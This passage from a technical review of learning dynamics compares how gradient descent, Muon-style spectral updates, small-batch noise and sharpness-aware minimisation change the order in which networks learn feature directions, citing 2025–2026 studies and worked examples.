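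Simon and colleagues made that measurement for self-supervised networks at standard scale and found two groups of eigenvalues, which match the sigmoid column. This is the best evidence that learning can still happen in steps when the initial weights are not small. It may not carry over to training with labels, because the self-supervised loss itself makes the weights multiply each other, so even a network with a fixed kernel would learn its embeddings in steps under such a loss.

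The results on feature-learning strength support the reply only indirectly. Late in training, networks with different large values of γ followed nearly the same loss curves, and by the end they computed similar functions, so a long early plateau seems to delay learning without changing the final function. But two networks can arrive at the same function after learning its parts in a different order. The lazy networks ended with different functions and had loss curves with a different slope, so a smooth curve at small γ is not simply a blurred version of the staircase at large γ.

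The reconstruction of Pythia-70M measures how many modes the changes in output involve, but not whether each one grows abruptly, so that question remains open for language models. Testing this would require checkpoints close enough together to capture a single direction growing, and a way to identify the same direction in several training runs.

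## How the optimiser changes the order of learning, 2025 and 2026

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The growth laws that set the order of learning are derived from gradient flow, but many large networks train with other optimisers, which can produce a different order from the same data.

In a two-layer linear network with white inputs, the data determine the directions the network learns and their final strengths s_k. Gradient flow learns the strongest direction first because it moves each weight in proportion to its slope, which is w(s_k − w²) when both weights of direction k equal w. An update rule that does not depend on the size of the slope keeps the same directions and final strengths, but need not learn the strongest direction first.

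### Muon: every direction at the same speed

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is such a rule. It averages the gradient of each weight matrix over recent steps and sets all the nonzero singular values of the result to 1. Computing an exact singular value decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses an approximation. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and no averaging. They credit the main result for linear networks to Vasudeva and colleagues.

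Write orth(·) for the operation that sets the nonzero singular values to 1. With white inputs and very small steps, the weights follow

dW_1/dt = orth(W_2ᵀ (Σ_yx − W_2 W_1)), dW_2/dt = orth((Σ_yx − W_2 W_1) W_1ᵀ)

Suppose the weights start aligned, so that direction k has its own unit vector z_k in the space of hidden units, with incoming weight a_k and outgoing weight b_k. The matrix inside the first orth is then

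Σ_k b_k (s_k − a_k b_k) z_k r_kᵀ

The vectors z_k are perpendicular to each other, and so are the r_k, so this sum is already a singular value decomposition. Its singular values are the slopes b_k(s_k − a_k b_k). The orth operation replaces each of them by 1 until the direction is complete, and the same happens in the other layer:

da_k/dt = 1 and db_k/dt = 1 while a_k b_k < s_k

Starting from almost zero, both weights equal t, so the strength is

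u_k(t) = min(t², s_k)

All directions grow along the same curve, and direction k stops growing at time √s_k. The weakest direction finishes first because it has the least to grow. On the two-input dataset, with singular values 3 and 1, the weak direction finishes at time 1 and the strong one at 1.73.

The path also avoids the saddle where the network has learned only the strong direction. Both strengths are 1 at time 1, and only the strong one grows after that. The weights start near the saddle at the origin but leave it at full speed, however small they are initially. Reducing the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 delays learning by 0.01 units of time, whereas under gradient flow it doubles the wait before learning.

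The derivation assumes aligned weights. Dragutinović and colleagues justify this by silent alignment, but silent alignment is a property of gradient flow, and they say in their analysis of attention that it does not occur under the spectral rule. Their simulation from small random weights is better support, since it follows the predicted curves closely. In the simulation, the strength of a direction oscillates around its target once the direction is learned, because the steps are finite and even a tiny leftover error produces a full-sized update. Averaging over recent steps did not remove the oscillations.

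Dragutinović and colleagues found the same change in linear attention trained on in-context regression. Under gradient flow, heads grow one after another, and the time to learn an input direction with variance λ is proportional to 1/(λ²ε). Under spectral gradient flow, all heads grow together, and with long prompts the time is proportional to λ^(−1/3) and does not depend on ε. For variances of 2 and 1, the learning times differ by a factor of 4 under gradient flow and 1.26 under spectral gradient flow. The high-variance direction still finishes first under the spectral rule because its final weight, 1/λ, is smaller.

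### What the lost order costs

Growing every direction at once helps when weak directions matter. Earlier studies found that Muon learns rare classes and rarely mentioned facts more evenly than other optimisers do. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks where it does harm.

In one experiment, each MNIST image had one bright pixel added at a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify the images by either the digit's shape or the pixel. A small convolutional network was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, and separately with Muon. The network relied on the shape alone for much longer with stochastic gradient descent than with Muon. At the end of training, on test images where the pixel's position matched the wrong digit, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent mostly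 used the shape, while the one trained with Muon mostly used the pixel.

When the pixel was faint, the network trained with gradient descent reached the higher peak accuracy on images without it, but when the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, the network trained with Muon did. This fits the theory, in which gradient descent favours the stronger feature and Muon favours neither.

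Their next task required a network to learn a shared representation. A linear network had seven input sources, seven output destinations and one shared hidden layer. Each source encoded the same four items in its own way, and training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. Gradient descent and the spectral rule both fitted those 14, but only the network trained by gradient descent also got the other 35 right. Its hidden layer had a rank of about four, while the hidden layer trained by the spectral rule had a much higher effective rank. Under gradient descent, a shared solution grows faster because many combinations contribute to its gradient, and the orth operation removes this advantage.

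The evidence from transformers is weaker. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With stochastic gradient descent, it also learned the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2, but with Muon it did not. The advantage of gradient descent disappeared when they reduced the rank of the heads, or when they used cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation or fully connected layers, as most practical transformers do. Adam, another common optimiser, also failed on the original task. These experiments were small enough to run in minutes, so they show that losing the order of learning can hurt, but not how often it does in large models.

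### Small batches bring back part of the order

Muon learns different directions at equal speeds only when the gradients are exact. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that noise from small batches can restore the sequential order.

In the aligned two-layer network, the spectral rule uses only the sign of a direction's remaining error e = s − u. Now add symmetric random noise with standard deviation ν to the error before taking the sign. If e is large compared with ν, the sign is almost always correct and the update has its full size. If e is small, the sign is wrong nearly half the time, and the updates mostly cancel. The average update is then about 0.8 e/ν, so it is again proportional to the error. After a change of time units, each strength follows

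du/dt = √u (s − u)

Near zero, the weight √u grows at a constant rate proportional to s. Stronger directions therefore learn faster, but there is still no long wait at the saddle. On the two-input dataset, the strong direction reaches half its final strength at time 1.02 and the weak one at 1.76. At time 1.02, the weak direction is at 22% of its final strength. Without noise it would already be fully learned, and under gradient flow from tiny weights it would have barely started.

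Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that this predicts much shorter delays than they saw in their small-batch simulations. They suspect the noise model is too simple, because it spreads the noise evenly over all directions. Adding layers also sharpens the separation. With L weight matrices, √u becomes u^(1−1/L), which approaches the sigmoid law of two-layer gradient flow as L grows.

In simulations of low-rank matrix reconstruction, Muon learned the directions in parallel with full batches and one after another with small batches. In a 20-layer diagonal network, full-batch sign updates reached a low loss but spread the solution over many coordinates, while small batches recovered the five relevant ones. Adding noise of infinite variance also worked, because the update size stays bounded however large the noise is.

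The evidence from transformers is indirect, because it comes from the effective rank of the weights at the end of training, which does not show the order in which a network learned. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet with smaller batches ended with weights of lower effective rank. A language model with 162 million weights showed the same trend, but a fourfold increase in batch size raised its total effective rank by only 0.6%.

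Small batches do not always restore the preference for simple solutions. In the task with seven sources, the spectral rule failed to find the shared solution even with only 14 examples per batch. How much noise a given task needs is an open question.

### Noise under plain gradient descent

Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the noise averages to zero, so it can't change the average step as it does for Muon. It could still affect the order of learning by pushing weights off a saddle early. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. They used anisotropic Langevin dynamics, a continuous model in which the weights follow the gradient and also receive random kicks whose size depends on the current weights and on the direction.

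For white Gaussian inputs, fresh examples at every step, and aligned, balanced weights, each direction has its own equation. The gradient contributes the usual speed for L weight matrices, L u^(2−2/L) (s − u). The kicks have a variance per unit of time of

(η/b) L² u^(4−4/L) [2(s − u)² + σ²]

where η is the learning rate, b the batch size and σ² the variance of any random errors in the training labels.

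Without label errors, the standard deviation of the noise is the gradient's speed multiplied by √(2η/b). The noise is weakest at the saddle, where the speed is close to zero, and strongest when the direction is growing fastest, which is at half its final strength with two weight matrices and at 60% with four. It then vanishes as the direction reaches its target. For a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch of one example, √(2η/b) is 0.1, so the noise makes progress uneven without overwhelming it.

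This kind of noise does little to help a network escape a saddle. Label errors don't help either, because their contribution also shrinks with the weights. In a network with six weight matrices, Corlouer and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent learned five directions in the same order as full-batch gradient descent, strongest first, but more slowly. Their continuous model also learned in that order, but its timing was wrong. In one comparison, it finished in 30 units of time, while actual stochastic gradient descent took 200.

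The conclusion about order rests mainly on these simulations, because the equations for separate directions assume alignment throughout. Alignment removes the noise that one direction creates in another. In Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath's search for a hidden direction, this kind of noise determines how many training examples are needed.

At the end of training, label errors keep each strength fluctuating around s, with a variance of about (η/2b) L σ² s^(2−2/L).

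### Sharpness-aware minimisation: minor features first

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can reverse the order of learning. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to find solutions where the loss stays low even when the weights change slightly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

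Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied SAM in diagonal networks, where each input coordinate has its own chain of weights. Their main analysis uses two layers and a single training example with features μ_1 < μ_2 < ... and a positive label. The loss is logistic, which means that it keeps falling as the output grows, so the strengths have no finite target. If both weights of coordinate j equal w_j, its strength is u_j = w_j². After a change of time units that leaves the path unchanged,

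du_j/dt = 2μ_j (1 − ρμ_j/n) u_j, where n = √(2 Σ_j μ_j² w_j²)

For gradient descent ρ is zero, so the largest feature always grows fastest. SAM's uphill move shrinks every weight, and it shrinks the weights of large features by the largest proportion. The next update is proportional to these reduced weights, so the growth of large features slows the most. Features of size near n/(2ρ) therefore grow fastest. As the weights grow, so does n, and the fastest growth shifts from minor features to major ones.

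The initial weight α, equal for all coordinates, determines which of three things happens. For features 1 and 2 and ρ = 0.1:

- If α is below a threshold that lies between 0.032 and 0.060, all strengths eventually shrink to zero and the network learns nothing.
- Between that threshold and 0.095, the minor feature grows faster for a while before the major one takes over.
- Above 0.095, the major feature grows fastest from the start.

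These limits are proportional to ρ. The effect therefore needs initial weights comparable in size to the uphill step, but the weights don't have to be tiny.

Moon and colleagues give several reasons why saddles play no part in this. Saddle-to-saddle learning needs initial weights close to zero and activates coordinates that were inactive, whereas here every coordinate is active from the start and the lead passes smoothly from one to another. Shrinking the initial weights towards zero eventually stops SAM from learning. The loss can still plateau while the minor features grow, so a plateau followed by a drop does not prove that the weights were near a saddle.

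SAM needs more than one layer to change the order of learning. With a single layer and one example, the gradient points along μ wherever SAM evaluates it, so SAM follows the same path as gradient descent. With two layers, SAM still favours the same final solution as gradient descent if the loss goes to zero, but the network uses different features during training. A variant of SAM that moves every weight uphill by the same amount can also change the final solution. In a two-layer network, it permanently discards any feature whose weights start below ρ, even if it is the largest.

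The proofs of the three ranges cover two-layer networks trained on one example. Moon and colleagues derived a similar growth rate for networks with more layers, and saw the same pattern in simulations of deeper networks with several examples. In convolutional networks trained on MNIST, SAM put more emphasis on faint background pixels than gradient descent did, which fits the theory only in a general way.

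### Three rules on one example

The table compares the three rules on the diagonal network with features 1 and 2, with all weights starting at 0.07 and ρ = 0.1. In a diagonal network, the idealised form of Muon reduces to taking the sign of each weight's gradient, as Dragutinović and colleagues note. Training time is not comparable across the rules, so the table compares them at equal values of the network's output, u_1 + 2u_2. The numbers come from solving the equations for each rule.

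| Output (0.015 at the start) | u_2/u_1, gradient descent | u_2/u_1, idealised Muon | u_2/u_1, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Under gradient descent, the major feature's lead over the minor one keeps widening throughout training. Muon raises both features equally, because both gradients have the same sign. SAM raises the minor feature first, and the major one catches up at an output of about 0.08, when the loss has fallen by only 5%.

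The rules differ even more when the weights start at 0.01. When the output reaches 1, the ratio is about 70 under gradient descent and still 1 under Muon. Under SAM, both strengths shrink to zero, so the output never reaches 1.
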